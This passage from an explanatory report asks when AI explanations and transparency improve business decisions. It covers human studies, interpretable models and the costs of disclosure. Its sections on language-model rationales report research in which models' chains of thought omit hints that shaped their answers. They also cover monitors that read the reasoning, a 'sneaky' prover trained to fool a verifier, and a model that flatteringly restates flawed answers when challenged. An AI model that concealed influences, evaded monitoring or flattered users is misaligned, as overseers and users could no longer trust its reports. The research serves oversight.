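In the first, participants played loan officers and decided how to divide a real, interest-free loan of $10,000 between two unemployed borrowers. An AI had classified one borrower as low risk and the other as high risk. About 80% of participants chose to see these classifications, but only about 45% chose to see an explanation when Chan offered one.

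Chan paid some participants more if the borrowers repaid the loan, as a lender might. These participants were more likely than others to look at the AI's prediction and to avoid the explanation, especially if he had told them that it might involve race and gender. In one condition that drew attention to fairness checks, they skipped the explanation about 10 percentage points more often than people with neutral pay. The gap almost vanished when he replaced the demographic details with arbitrary ones, so people did not dislike extra information in general. They seem to have preferred not to know that the profitable choice might also be discriminatory.

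The second experiment removed the question of fairness. Participants assessed a loan that an AI had labelled high risk, possibly because the borrower had been out of work for two years. They said how much they would pay to learn whether this gap was the reason. They then learned for free that the borrower had spent the two years studying full time for a professional certificate, which is no cause for concern.

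This should have made the explanation more valuable, because participants needed it to find out whether the AI had based the label on the gap. If it had, they now knew that it had misread the gap and they could disregard the warning. Otherwise, the warning still stood. Yet the amount they were willing to pay for the explanation fell by 25.6%. It rose, by 23.7%, only when Chan took them through the reasoning step by step.

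Retailers are likely to face the same difficulty. An allocator who knows that the shelves were empty last month may think she has all the information she needs and ignore the explanation of a low forecast. But she can't tell whether to correct the forecast until she knows whether the model adjusted for the empty shelves. A note beside the forecast could read: "This forecast treats last month's sales as normal. Was the product in stock?"

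The participants were not professional lenders, and each made one unfamiliar decision. A loan officer might look at more explanations because an auditor could ask about them later, or fewer because she has 50 applications to get through. Low use reduces the benefit of an explanation tool. If explanations raise accuracy by four percentage points among staff who read them, and 45% of staff do, the average gain across all staff is 1.8 points.

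### Conditions under which explanations have helped

Explanations have been most useful where they made a recommendation quicker to check. Suppose one recommendation in ten is seriously wrong and each such error costs the retailer $60. Checking a recommendation takes an allocator ten minutes, which costs $5, and catches half of the errors. A check therefore saves 0.1 × 0.5 × $60 = $3 on average, less than it costs, so a sensible allocator will accept every recommendation unchecked. If an explanation directs her to the one record that matters and cuts the check to two minutes, the cost falls to $1 and checking becomes worthwhile. The heatmap in the factory worked like this. An explanation that takes longer to read than the original task takes to do makes checking slower, and staff will reasonably skip it.

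It also helps if the person and the system have different information, as in the house-price experiment. But Chan's second experiment suggests that people may fail to combine their own knowledge with the explanation unless the software or a trainer shows them how.

Feedback may matter just as much. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human--AI synergy* (2025) reanalyzes the experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues pooled, looking at whether participants were told after each decision if they had been right. It suggests that explanations work better when combined with such feedback. That is plausible, because people who see outcomes as well as explanations can learn not only what the model relied on but also which explanations tend to accompany mistakes. The comparison is again between different experiments, so feedback may not be the cause. In the car-price experiment,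 where explanations had no measurable benefit, participants received no feedback.

Allocators get some feedback from sales every week, but recruiters get none on the applicants they reject. If explanations need feedback to be useful, hiring is one of the areas where they are less likely to help, even though legal and public demand for them is strongest there.

To guard against automation bias, Matschak and colleagues recommend having staff write down their own answer before seeing the AI's explanation, read a reminder that the final decision is theirs, and justify any change of mind. Their experiment doesn't support any of these measures. Participants had already given an initial answer, which was needed to count their switches, and they still made more bad switches than good ones. Requiring people to justify a change might help more, but it would also discourage good switches. Written reasons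 from the AI also carry a risk of persuasion, which *The Narrative AI Advantage* (Lane and Boussioux, 2025) examined with people screening innovations.

An employer might also value an explanation that led recruiters to treat applicants more fairly, even if it didn't make their decisions more accurate. *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (2026), a study of parole decisions, warns that judging people and AI only by their joint accuracy risks encouraging unfair decisions. But the loan officers in Chan's study avoided explanations most when they expected to read about race and gender and had money at stake. An employer that wants fairer decisions can't make the explanation optional, and should check that its pay incentives don't encourage recruiters to avoid it.

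## Can a language model's written reasons be relied on in a business decision?

A manager can rely on a language model's written reasons only as far as she can check them. Language models, the technology behind ChatGPT, generate text piece by piece from patterns learned in training. Firms use them to compare suppliers, screen proposals and sort applications, and the model often gives a paragraph of reasons with its recommendation. Those reasons may be true and useful, but the model generates them the same way as its other text, and they are not a record of how it reached the recommendation.

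### A good reason may not be the real one

Suppose the clothing retailer gives a language model a folder of documents and asks which of two factories should make next winter's jackets. The model recommends factory B, and its written reason is that B delivers in three weeks while A takes five. That is true and a good reason to choose B. But the folder also contains an email in which the chief executive says she likes B, and without that email the model would have recommended A despite B's faster delivery.

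B may still be the right choice, but the stated reason can mislead the retailer's buyer if she uses it to predict what the model will do next. She might assume that the model would switch to A if A became faster, when it wouldn't. In lending, a stated reason that differs from the real one can also cause legal trouble, because the reasons a US lender sends to rejected applicants have to be the real ones.

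Sarkar (2024) argues in *Large Language Models Cannot Explain Themselves* that the reasons a language model writes for its output are not really explanations, because they don't accurately reflect the process behind it. He thinks they can still be valuable for prompting people to think critically. Unlike these written reasons, the figures from SHAP and similar methods at least depend on the model's behaviour, because those methods run the model on altered inputs.

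Teofili, Firmani and colleagues (2026), in *Can we trust LLM Self-Explanations for Entity Resolution?*, tested this on a routine business task, deciding whether two records describe the same customer or product. Three language models answered on ten datasets and explained which parts of the records mattered and which changes would have reversed the answer. These explanations were often unstable and poorly matched what happened when the records were changed. Established post-hoc methods were much more trustworthy, but running them on language models cost too much to be practical. The researchers also tried a compromise that uses the model's own explanation as a first guess about where to look, then tests it. It produced explanations of similar quality to the post-hoc methods at as little as a tenth of the cost.

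### Planting a hint

Researchers can test whether a model's written reasoning leaves out something that influenced its answer. They ask the model a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint added, such as a note that a professor thinks the answer is C. If the answer changes to C, the hint probably caused the change, and the researchers check whether the reasoning mentions it.

Some answers change by chance, so the test must allow for that. Suppose a model answers 100 questions with four options each. With hints added, 30 answers switch to the hinted option and four switch to one of the other two. This suggests that about two switches per option happen by chance, so the hint caused about 28 of the 30. If the reasoning mentions the hint in seven of these 28 cases, its faithfulness is about 7 / 28 = 25%.

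*Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen, Benton and colleagues, 2025) tested two reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer. The test measured how often a model that used a hint in the prompt to reach its answer mentioned that hint in its chain of thought. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet did so 25% of the time on average, and DeepSeek's R1 did so 39% of the time. The reasoning that left out the hint was on average longer than the reasoning that mentioned it, so a manager can't take a long rationale as a sign of a complete one.

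Chen and colleagues also trained models on tasks that rewarded them for following a planted hint to a wrong answer. The models learned to follow the hint in more than 99% of cases, but in five of the six tasks, their reasoning mentioned it less than 2% of the time.

Developers have since replaced both models, and the test was harsh because a model can copy a hinted answer without working anything out. Emmons and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported in *When Chain of Thought is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors* (2025) that models are much less able to hide what influenced their answer when they need the written steps to solve the problem. The steps of a long stock calculation should therefore be better evidence of how a model reached its answer than a paragraph on why one supplier seems better than another.

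### How far can developers monitor the reasoning?

AI developers hope to catch dangerous behaviour by reading a model's chain of thought. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, including researchers from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, called this a promising but fragile opportunity. They warned that further training could make the reasoning less informative.

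OpenAI's *Monitoring Monitorability* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, December 2025) found that misbehaviour was easier to detect with access to a model's reasoning than from its actions and final answers alone. Longer reasoning was generally easier to monitor. Monitorability is a more modest standard than faithfulness, since reasoning can omit some influences and still reveal that a model is about to cheat on a test.

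*Reasoning Models Struggle to Control their Chains of Thought* (2026) tested whether models could shape their reasoning on request, for instance by avoiding certain words. Claude Sonnet 4.5 managed this 2.7% of the time in its chain of thought and 61.9% in its final answer. This is reassuring for developers, who can read the chain of thought. A manager usually gets a summary of it or a rationale in the final answer, which a model can shape more easily.

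### What rationales did to the screening of 48 innovations

The largest test of written reasons in a business-like decision took place at MIT Solve, which runs competitions for social ventures. In *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, 2025), 228 people screened 48 real entries to a 2024 competition on health equity. They made 3,002 decisions on whether an entry met the minimum standard for the next round.

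An earlier version of the paper, by Lane, Boussioux and the same team, describes the experiment's design. Of the screeners, 72 counted as experts because they worked for MIT Solve, funded it or reviewed for it, and the other 156 came from the wider community. GPT-4 recommended passing or failing each proposal. The researchers randomly assigned each screener to two of three conditions: no AI, the recommendation alone, or the recommendation with a written rationale.

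The researchers judged the screeners' decisions against those of four experts who assessed the proposals in depth. A wrong rejection is a proposal that a screener rejected but the experts would have advanced. Two of the table's figures come from Charles Ayoubi, one of the researchers, who gave them in the ESSEC Knowledge podcast *The Human-AI Oversight Paradox*. The rest come from *AI explanations can weaken independent judgment*, an account of the paper's 2026 version by the consultancy Okoone.

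| | No AI | Recommendation only | Recommendation and rationale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decisions that matched the AI's recommendation | 54% | about 75% | about 75% |
| Wrong AI rejections that screeners overrode | – | about 80% | about 40% |
| Decision quality in the 2026 version, compared with no AI | – | Better | No improvement |

In 54% of cases, people agreed by coincidence with a recommendation they hadn't seen, so the AI's advice raised agreement by about 21 percentage points.

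The second row shows the harm done when the AI wrongly recommended rejecting a good proposal. Screeners who saw no rationale rejected 20% of these proposals, while those who saw one rejected 60%. The researchers call correctly overruling the AI in such cases a "productive override". Wright (2026) reports in *AI explanations may do more harm than good* that the new version concludes that the rationales reduced these overrides because people read the persuasive text instead of checking the proposal themselves.

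Overall agreement was about the same in both AI conditions, possibly because wrong rejections were rare. If the AI wrongly rejected four of the 48 proposals, cutting the override rate for those four from 80% to 40% would raise overall agreement by only about three points.

The result would also be less certain if wrong rejections were rare. Each proposal received about 63 decisions, but these are repeated judgements of the same text, so one unusually convincing rationale could have swayed many people. With different proposals, overrides might fall by much less or much more.

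The versions of the paper also differ on how AI with rationales compares with no AI. In 2025, Lane and colleagues reported that both AI conditions outperformed unaided screening. In the 2026 version, only the plain recommendation did. Both versions found that adding a rationale to the recommendation did not improve quality, so that is the safer conclusion.

The rationales in effect made screeners stricter, since screeners also made the opposite error less often, advancing fewer proposals that the experts would have failed. Okoone notes that the researchers think this might suit fraud detection or quality control, neither of which the experiment tested, because missing a bad case there can cost more than investigating a good one.

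The expert benchmark can't show which ventures would have succeeded. The four experts read the same kind of application as the screeners, and nobody has tracked what became of the rejected ventures. A proposal near the pass mark could also change from "promising" to "weak" if one expert changed her mind. The 2025 paper suggests that rationales may filter out unconventional ideas in particular, but experts can undervalue them too, so agreement with the experts is a poor test of that claim.

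### Facts are easier to check than opinions

The earlier version of the paper separates objective criteria, which a screener can check in the application, from subjective ones, which depend on personal judgement. When the AI recommended failing a proposal on objective grounds, adding a rationale made no significant difference to how often screeners followed the recommendation. When the grounds were subjective, screeners followed it 12 percentage points more often with a rationale. The effect was similar for experts and non-experts.

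Mouse-tracking data support this, as screeners who clicked more on the AI's objective reasons for failing a proposal were more likely to override its decision, especially when they had a rationale to examine. But they may have clicked more because they already suspected a mistake. In the Foster School of Business's *AI in the Driver's Seat?*, Boussioux says that experts examined the suggestions more critically than others did, but usually ended up agreeing with them and saved no time.

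LMU München's *Medizinische Diagnosen* reports a better result from an experiment in which 101 radiologists diagnosed real cases from scans, some without AI and others with one of three kinds of advice from a language model. Those who received a step-by-step explanation were right 12.2 percentage points more often than those without AI. A bare diagnosis or a list of possible diagnoses helped less, and radiologists who saw the list were more likely to follow wrong suggestions.

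The 12.2 points include the benefit of the advice itself, so the explanation accounts for only part of them. But the contrast with MIT Solve makes sense, because the radiologists, like the factory workers with heatmaps, could check the explanation against the image, while a screener who reads that a venture "lacks a compelling vision" has nothing to check it against.

A confidence figure may sometimes help people catch a model's mistakes better than a written explanation does. SmarterArticles' *When AI Should Not Explain Itself* (2026) describes experiments by Cohen, Kraus and colleagues in which people caught 16.2% of a model's mistakes when it explained its answer and 37.5% when it gave only the probability that the answer was right. The researchers warned of a "persuasion paradox" in the first draft of their paper. In the revision, posted in August 2026, they dropped that phrase and reported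 that the differences among the four kinds of support tested narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.055). They now conclude that no single kind of support works for every task.

### What checkable reasoning costs

Developers can train a model to write solutions that are easier to check, but the model may then solve fewer problems. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues at OpenAI measured this on school maths problems in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (2024). A large model (the prover) wrote solutions, and a much smaller one (the verifier) estimated whether each was correct.

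The prover was rewarded in its helpful role for correct solutions that convinced the verifier, and in its sneaky role for wrong solutions that did so. The researchers then retrained the verifier on both kinds of solution and repeated the process. As the verifier became harder to fool, the helpful prover had to write solutions that were easy to recognize as correct.

Training the prover for correct answers alone helped it solve more problems, but people with limited time became worse at judging its solutions. Training for checkability avoided this but achieved only about half the gain in accuracy. For example, if training for correct answers alone raised a model's accuracy from 60% to 80%, the checkable version would reach about 70%. The researchers called the lost accuracy a legibility tax.

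*Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026) tries to avoid the loss by using two models. One solves the problem, and the other rewrites the solution so that it is easier to check. This works well for mathematics, where a proof's validity doesn't depend on who wrote it. It would be less satisfactory for a rejected job applicant, because the second model would be justifying a decision that the first had already made.

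A firm can also pay for more computation to make a model's reasoning easier to monitor without losing accuracy. OpenAI found that a smaller model reasoning at length can match a larger one reasoning briefly, and that the smaller model's chain of thought is easier to monitor. OpenAI calls the cost of the extra computation a monitorability tax.

### Language models built to be interpretable

Another approach is to make the model's workings readable, so that nobody has to rely on its written explanations. The loss in performance varies widely with the task.

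A language model that sorts text into categories can show what its answer is based on with almost no loss of accuracy. *Concept Bottleneck Large Language Models* (Sun, Oikarinen and colleagues, 2025) describes models that first score a text on named concepts and then base their answer on a weighted sum of those scores. If a retailer sorted customer reviews this way, the concepts might include "too small" and "poor stitching", and an analyst could see how much each one contributed to the result. On the tasks tested, these models were about as accurate as black-box models. The scores still come from a neural network, so the analyst could see that "too small" counted heavily but not why the model found it in a particular review.

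The internal workings of a language model are much harder to make readable, because each unit in an ordinary model connects to a great many others. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI, in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), trained small models with nearly all of these connections set to zero. They could then isolate the few parts that performed a simple task, such as choosing the right mark to close a quotation in computer code. These parts were about one-sixteenth the size of those in ordinary models of similar ability. But the sparse models needed 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power to match ordinary models, which rules them out for commercial use at present.

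Guide Labs, an American start-up, claims a much smaller loss of performance for Steerling-8B, which it released in February 2026. The model passes its calculations through a layer of concepts that people can inspect, and the company says it achieves about 90% of the capability of comparable models. Those models are similar in size to Steerling-8B and much weaker than the best commercial models, so a firm that switched from one of the best commercial models would lose more than a tenth of the capability it had.

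### What can a manager check instead?

A manager can check the material a recommendation is based on, even if she can't check the model's reasoning. Suppose a language model advises the allocator to send 57 jackets to a store. It writes that the store's jacket sales rose by 12% last week and that a trade report contains a forecast of a cold December.

She can look for the forecast in the trade report, but the report may not exist, or it may predict a cold December in another country. To check the sales figure, she needs the query that fetched the data, which shows the store, the dates and any exclusions. If the query counted online orders that customers collected in the store, the 12% may be calculated correctly but from the wrong sales. The retailer can make checking easier by having the language model write the query and the formula and having ordinary software run them. Anyone can then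 rerun the calculation and get the same answer.

More and more firms use language models as agents that carry out tasks such as placing orders or changing records. The most useful evidence about an agent is a log of what it did. The surrounding software should write this log, because an agent's own account of its actions is generated text, just like its written reasons.

Data & Society's *The Oversight Fallacy* (2026), based on fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory, describes three ways to oversee agents: reconstructing events afterwards, watching for serious failures while the agent works, and restricting its task and permissions before it starts. Each has limits. For example, a log read on Monday can show that an agent ordered 570 jackets instead of 57 on Friday, but the factory may already have cut the cloth. A cap on order size would have blocked the order.

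Asking the model to defend its recommendation is a poor substitute for these checks. State of AI summarises a study by Randazzo, Kellogg and colleagues of more than 70 Boston Consulting Group consultants. When the consultants challenged a language model's answer or pointed out an inconsistency, the model tended to restate the flawed answer more forcefully, adding flattery and unrequested comparisons.

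Checking each stated reason also won't reveal the reasons the model left out. The MIT Solve researchers suggest showing the case for and against each proposal, though they haven't yet tested whether this helps. The retailer can run the hint test itself for an influence it already suspects. In the case of the two factories, the buyer would ask the same question perhaps 20 times with the chief executive's email in the folder and 20 times without it, because a language model's answers vary from one run to the next. If the model picks factory B 18 times with the email and six times without it, delivery time was not the main reason, even if the model gave it as the main reason in its rationale.

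## When is transparency worth what it costs?

Transparency is worthwhile when it improves final decisions enough to outweigh the loss of model accuracy and secrecy and the extra staff time and computing. A firm can estimate much of this before committing to a system, starting with how often staff follow good recommendations and correct bad ones.

### From model accuracy to final accuracy

Suppose the clothing retailer's software recommends whether to book a second jacket delivery for a store, and the allocator decides yes or no. Let *a* be the share of recommendations that are right, *w* the share of right recommendations that she wrongly overrides, and *c* the share of wrong recommendations that she corrects. With only two options, overriding a wrong recommendation always gives the right decision, so

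final accuracy = a(1 − w) + (1 − a)c.

The term a(1 − w) covers the right recommendations she follows, and (1 − a)c covers the wrong ones she corrects. The numbers in the table are invented.

| System | a | w | c | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black box | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 86.5% |
| Interpretable model | 0.88 | 0.05 | 0.40 | 88.4% |
| Interpretable model, with more wrong overrides | 0.88 | 0.10 | 0.40 | 84.0% |

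The interpretable model is two points less accurate than the black box, a plausible loss on business records. It still leads to better decisions if reading it helps the allocator correct 40% of its mistakes instead of 10%. But if reading it also leads her to reject twice as many good recommendations, as may have happened at Tapestry, her decisions are worse than with the black box. The two systems lead to equally good decisions when *w* for the interpretable model is about 7%.

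Wrong overrides matter so much because most recommendations are right. When *a* is 0.88, raising *w* by one percentage point lowers final accuracy by 0.88 points, while raising *c* by one point increases it by only 0.12 points. For each additional percentage point of correct recommendations the allocator rejects, she would have to correct over seven more percentage points of the incorrect ones to make up for the lost accuracy.

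The formula also shows whether overrides are helping at all. They improve on the system's own accuracy only if

(1 − a)c > a × w.

With the black box, corrections add 1 point to accuracy and wrong overrides subtract 4.5. If the allocator accepted every recommendation, she would be right 90% of the time, more often than in any row of the table. A firm comparing displays should therefore also include automatic acceptance as an option, perhaps with overrides only where staff know something the model doesn't. This option won't be available for high-risk systems in the EU once the AI Act's oversight rules apply.

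### Estimating *w* and *c* in a pilot

The retailer can estimate *a* from past records, but *w* and *c* depend on its staff. To measure them, it could randomly assign allocators to the black box alone, the black box with an explanation, or the interpretable model. For each decision it would record the recommendation, the final choice and whether the store turned out to need the delivery.

Suppose allocators make 1,000 decisions with the interpretable model, which is right 880 times and wrong 120 times. If they override 44 of the right recommendations and 48 of the wrong ones, *w* is 44 / 880 = 5% and *c* is 48 / 120 = 40%. The estimate of *c* is based on only 120 cases, so its 95% confidence interval is about 31% to 49%.

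A pilot of this size is too small to choose between the systems in the table. The retailer would need nearly 5,000 decisions with each system to have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference between 86.5% and 88.4%. It would need more if a few allocators made most of the decisions, because each person's habits affect all their decisions.

A firm can save time by testing staff on past cases and including extra cases in which the system was wrong. But people who keep seeing bad recommendations may become more suspicious than they would be at work, which would raise both *w* and *c*. A lender also never learns whether the applicants it refused would have repaid, so it can calculate *w* and *c* for refusals only if it approves a random sample of applicants it would otherwise refuse.

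The formula no longer applies when the allocator chooses a quantity, because she can replace a wrong number with a worse one. The retailer should then compare her final quantities with the system's by average cost.

Costs also matter in a yes-or-no decision if one kind of error is more expensive. Suppose a missed delivery costs the retailer $200 in lost sales and an unnecessary one costs $50. In 1,000 decisions, the two systems might lead to these errors:

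| System | Missed deliveries | Unnecessary deliveries | Total errors | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black box | 35 | 100 | 135 | $12,000 |
| Interpretable model | 60 | 56 | 116 | $14,800 |

Allocators with the interpretable model make fewer errors but cost the retailer $2,800 more. To predict this, the retailer has to estimate *a*, *w* and *c* separately for recommendations to book a delivery and recommendations not to book one.

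### Staff time, engineering and computing

Better decisions may not save enough money to cover the cost of the system that produces them. If an error costs $100 on average, raising final accuracy by 1.9 percentage points saves $1.90 per decision. If staff who earn $30 an hour spend two extra minutes reading for each decision, their time costs $1.00, which leaves $0.90. A display that costs $45,000 a year to build and maintain would then break even at 50,000 decisions a year. A chain that restocks hundreds of stores every week might make that many decisions, but an employer that screens 2,000 applicants would not.

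There is some evidence on each of these costs, but little of it gives a monetary figure. In the nurse-scheduling study, explanations drew some of the planners' attention from the roster to the advice. Evite, Svetlova and Bucur (2025), in *Trade-offs in Financial AI*, interviewed 20 people who use, build or oversee AI in finance. One said that staff would rather type than use a tool that took an hour. Another pointed out that financial crime investigators have to clear cases within one to three days.

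Making explanations usable also takes work. One interviewee showed SHAP charts to a business team that was used to regression coefficients. The team could not understand them, so the interviewee had to turn each chart into a verbal category by hand, such as "linear" or "inverse". Others use language models to put SHAP values into plain words, but one warned that someone has to keep checking the result.

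Computing costs depend on the method and the number of cases. One interviewee described finding counterfactuals as a very expensive search if the model is big, while another, whose firm uses AI on a small scale, reported no major cost from running explanations. These are the interviewees' impressions, and Evite and colleagues did not collect billing data.

A black-box model can also add costs. Earlier research found that financial firms worried about long approval processes with supervisory authorities if they used more complex models. An interpretable model that spares a bank months of questions may be cheaper overall, even if it takes longer to build.

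### Showing the rules to people outside the firm

Explaining a demand forecast to the person who allocates stock does not change how many jackets customers want. But when a model scores people, those who learn its rules can change their behaviour to get a better score. An employer can therefore show a recruiter much more than it tells applicants.

In a study in Kenya, Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2025, *Manipulation-Robust Prediction*) measured how much this gaming reduces performance. They built an app that tracked phone use, as some digital lenders do, and used the data to predict traits such as income. They offered participants up to 1,000 Kenyan shillings if the app classified them as, for example, high earners. Some participants received more information about the app's prediction rule than others. The study had 1,557 participants, according to its 2020 version, *Manipulation-Proof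 Machine Learning*.

In the researchers' model, people change their behaviour until further effort would cost more than it earns. If a rule pays *b* for each unit of some behaviour, and changing it by *d* units costs ½kd², the best change is

d = b / k.

Suppose the app pays 10 shillings for each outgoing text and each incoming call. A participant will send five extra texts if *k* is 2 for texts, but will arrange only half an extra call on average if *k* is 20 for incoming calls, which are harder to fake because they depend on other people. A rule that withstands gaming therefore gives more weight to behaviour that is hard to fake.

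Some people are better than others at gaming the rule. In Kenya, those who described themselves as tech-savvy found it easier. The app therefore can't correct for gaming by subtracting the same amount from every score, and it may treat skill at gaming as a sign of a high income.

Revealing an ordinary rule reduced its predictive performance by 23%. For a rule designed to anticipate gaming, the reduction was only 9.3%, but with a standard error of 4.2 points, the true figure could be anywhere from about 1% to 18%. The experiment was deliberately hard because the researchers paid people to look like someone else. A borrower has a similar incentive to raise her score, but she also has to repay the loan.

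*Algorithmic Transparency with Strategic Users* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2023) used a mathematical model of hiring to identify conditions under which a firm gains by revealing its algorithm, even when applicants game it. For example, a warehouse that tells applicants it rewards forklift training may get more applicants who can drive a forklift. It would gain nothing by revealing that its model favours a certain style of CV. The paper has no data on how often these conditions occur and, according to a Carnegie Mellon University summary, did not study privacy or competition as reasons for secrecy.

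Both reasons can matter, because detailed explanations may reveal the model. Suppose a lender's score is a weighted sum of inputs, and each applicant receives an exact feature attribution measured from the average applicant. Income lowers the score by 2 points for someone who earns $40,000 and raises it by 4 points for someone who earns $60,000. A rival who sees both explanations can work out that each extra $1,000 adds 0.3 points (6 points over $20,000) and that the average income is about $46,700. If the two applicants differ on every input, their explanations reveal every weight in the model.

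A more complicated model would take more explanations to copy. The example shows that copying is possible, but not how often rivals try it or what it costs the lender.

Explanations based on similar past cases can reveal private information about other people. If a bank tells a rejected applicant that she resembles two borrowers who defaulted, and describes one as a 62-year-old dentist with a boat loan, someone in a small town may recognise him. Showing a stock allocator two weeks of past jacket sales doesn't carry this risk.

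Firms can limit these costs by giving each audience only what it needs.

| Audience | What the firm can show | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Employee making the decision | Inputs, uncertainty and reasons for this case | Reading time |
| Auditor or regulator | The model, test results and decision records, in confidence | Preparation |
| Customer or applicant | The main reasons in words, and any data she can correct | Gaming |
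| General public | The system's purpose, limits and overall test results | Help to rivals |

This division also fits US credit law, which requires a lender to give its reasons but not the weights in its score. The division is less secure when employees themselves gain from the system's output. A store manager who wants more stock and knows that last week's sales count for half the forecast could ask regular customers to buy on Saturday instead of Monday.

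### What practitioners choose

Many practitioners accept a less accurate model if they can explain it. In *Explainability Versus Accuracy of Machine Learning Models*, Hammann and Wouters (2025) asked 40 cost experts at a German car maker to choose a model for predicting how a design change will affect a car's cost, a task they do at work. Each expert chose a model in 16 scenarios.

The experts could choose a linear regression, a gradient-boosted black box or a model that looked up similar past products. They rated each model's explainability on a seven-point scale and learned how accurate it had been on the company's data.

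| Model | Average error (lower is better) | Explainability rating | Share of choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similar past products | 13.84 | 6.69 | 27% |
| Linear regression | 10.96 | 6.08 | 47% |
| Gradient-boosted regression | 8.77 | 2.67 | 26% |

If the errors were the same in every scenario, these choices would produce an average error of about 11.2, which is 27% higher than if the experts had always used the boosted model.

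In each scenario, the experts also rated the importance of explainability relative to accuracy on a 10-point scale. The rating rose by about 0.9 points when the estimated cost was 20% above target instead of 5%, and by about the same amount when production was 66 months away instead of 45. Uncertainty about the product and its market raised it by only about 0.4 points. All five factors in the study together accounted for just 12% of the variation in ratings.

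The experts reasoned that when a design is 20% over target, managers hold workshops and question every part, so the cost expert has to explain where the money goes. When it is 5% over, a small error could hide whether the team has met its target. Early in a project, precision matters less because the design will change. One expert disagreed, arguing that an uncertain project needs the boosted model because it can quickly estimate the cost of many possible designs.

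The study doesn't show whether the experts' choices led to better cost estimates. Most of the experts were new to machine learning, and the car maker, which funded the research, had little experience with it. People who used the boosted model every day might come to trust it more. The experts' preference may still be sensible, because a cost estimate that nobody can defend in a meeting may not change the design.

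The finance professionals seem at first to have the opposite priorities. Evite and colleagues asked them to rank accuracy, ease of understanding, compliance, cost and speed, and to explain their ranking. They generally treated accuracy and compliance as preconditions. They saw a system that lacked either as a liability, however clear it was. Ease of understanding determined whether anyone would use the system, and cost and speed limited what was practical.

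Despite their differences, both groups seem to ask whether a model is accurate enough before they ask whether they can explain it. Some of the car maker's experts also wanted a minimum level of accuracy, and one rejected the method based on similar products for individual assemblies because its error there was roughly 20%. But the two groups differ on what counts as accurate enough, and neither study measures this. The finance study used the rankings only to prompt discussion, and most of its participants came from Europe, where regulation is relatively strict.

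Regulation can rule out black-box models however well they perform. Two interviewees said that European banking authorities do not allow such models in decision-making, though this is their account of the rules. Another, working in Asia, described a black-box credit model that used data such as app logins. The bank's credit card base grew by 40%, bringing in about $5 million in transactions. It is unclear from the interview how much of this growth a readable model would have produced.

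### Is it inefficient to require simple models?

A regulator or head office may also want a simple model to keep its builder from pursuing the wrong goal. Blattner, Nelson and Spiess (2021) argue in *Unpacking the Black Box* that requiring a simple model for this purpose is often inefficient. In their mathematical model, an overseer and a builder have somewhat different goals, and the builder's best model is too complicated for the overseer to read in full.

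The overseer can either insist on a simple model, which she can control completely, or allow a complex one and set limits on a short summary of it, such as how the score varies with five chosen inputs. With the complex model, the builder follows her wishes on those five inputs and his own on everything else.

Where the two sides disagree about which predictions are best, the complex model is better for the overseer if

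what the summary misses of their disagreement < what a simple model misses of her ideal model,

with both sides measured as average squared differences. Suppose an employer's ideal score for applicants uses 100 details, but it disagrees with its hiring manager only about gaps in employment, which are more common among women. A short summary can show how the score treats those gaps. Insisting on a simple model would settle the same disagreement, but would also throw away most of the other 99 details.

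General explanation tools summarise a model using the inputs that best describe its average behaviour. Blattner and colleagues show that the overseer does better with a targeted summary, which covers the inputs most closely tied to the disagreement. If she worries about a gap between two groups, these are the inputs that best predict a person's group, even if other inputs predict repayment better.

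The test used US credit records for about 300,000 people who had opened a credit card in 2012. The lender wants to predict repayment as accurately as possible, while the regulator also wants a smaller gap between the scores of minority and other applicants. The complex model used boosted trees with 518 inputs, and the simple one was a linear regression with five inputs. The lender approves anyone whose predicted chance of repayment is at least 85%.

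| Model | Gap in approval rates | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Complex, no limits | 4.6 points | 0.093 |
| Simple, built to suit the lender | 1.8 points | 0.110 |
| Simple, built to suit the regulator | 1.0 points | 0.114 |
| Complex, limits on a general summary | 0.9 points | 0.103 |
| Complex, limits on a targeted summary | 0.04 points | 0.103 |

The complex model with a targeted summary predicted repayment better than either simple model and almost eliminated the gap in approvals. However, its gap in average scores was 4.0 points, slightly larger than the 3.5 points for the simple model built to suit the regulator.

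The result is strong evidence against requiring a five-input regression, but weaker evidence against interpretable models in general. The test did not include a generalised additive model with a curve for each of 30 inputs, which the benchmarks described earlier suggest would probably lose much less accuracy.

The overseer must also know in advance what she and the builder disagree about. A summary designed to show racial gaps would not reveal that a hospital's model underestimates asthma patients' risk. Someone reading the whole model might notice the error, but might also miss it, as data scientists in an earlier experiment missed most of the planted faults.

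The argument also leaves out the person who receives the recommendation. In the credit test, the model approves or refuses applicants and no employee can override it, so there is no *w* or *c*. If a simple model helps a loan officer correct more mistakes, the comparison doesn't include that benefit. It also omits any right the applicant has to understand the rule a lender applies to her. The case for simple models is therefore strongest where staff make good use of what they can read, or where the overseer can't say beforehand what might go wrong. There is also a mathematical case for them when the two sides disagree widely and no short summary can capture the disagreement.

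### Testing, monitoring and staged trials

Firms can also control a black-box model without seeing how it works, by checking its results. Before launch, the retailer can test the model on recent weeks left out of its training data, separately for small stores, promotions and holidays. After launch, it can compare forecasts with sales. One of the finance interviewees described similar quarterly checks for problems such as a drop in the incoming data.

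How quickly monitoring detects a drop in accuracy depends on how many decisions a firm makes and how soon it learns their results. If a system's accuracy falls from 90% to 85%, the firm needs about 250 decisions with known outcomes to have a good chance of noticing. A retailer that makes 500 delivery decisions a week has enough within days. An employer that hires 20 people a year would need more than 12 years, and by then it would have changed the model, the jobs or both.

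Blattner and colleagues also point out that anyone who judges a builder by results can mistake bad luck for a bad model. If many borrowers default in a recession, a regulator can't easily tell whether the lender took too much risk. They therefore suggest combining checks before launch with penalties for bad outcomes.

Some faults are also much easier to find in one way than another.

| Fault | Testing before launch | Monitoring after launch | Allocator who sees inputs and reasons |
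|---|---|---|---|
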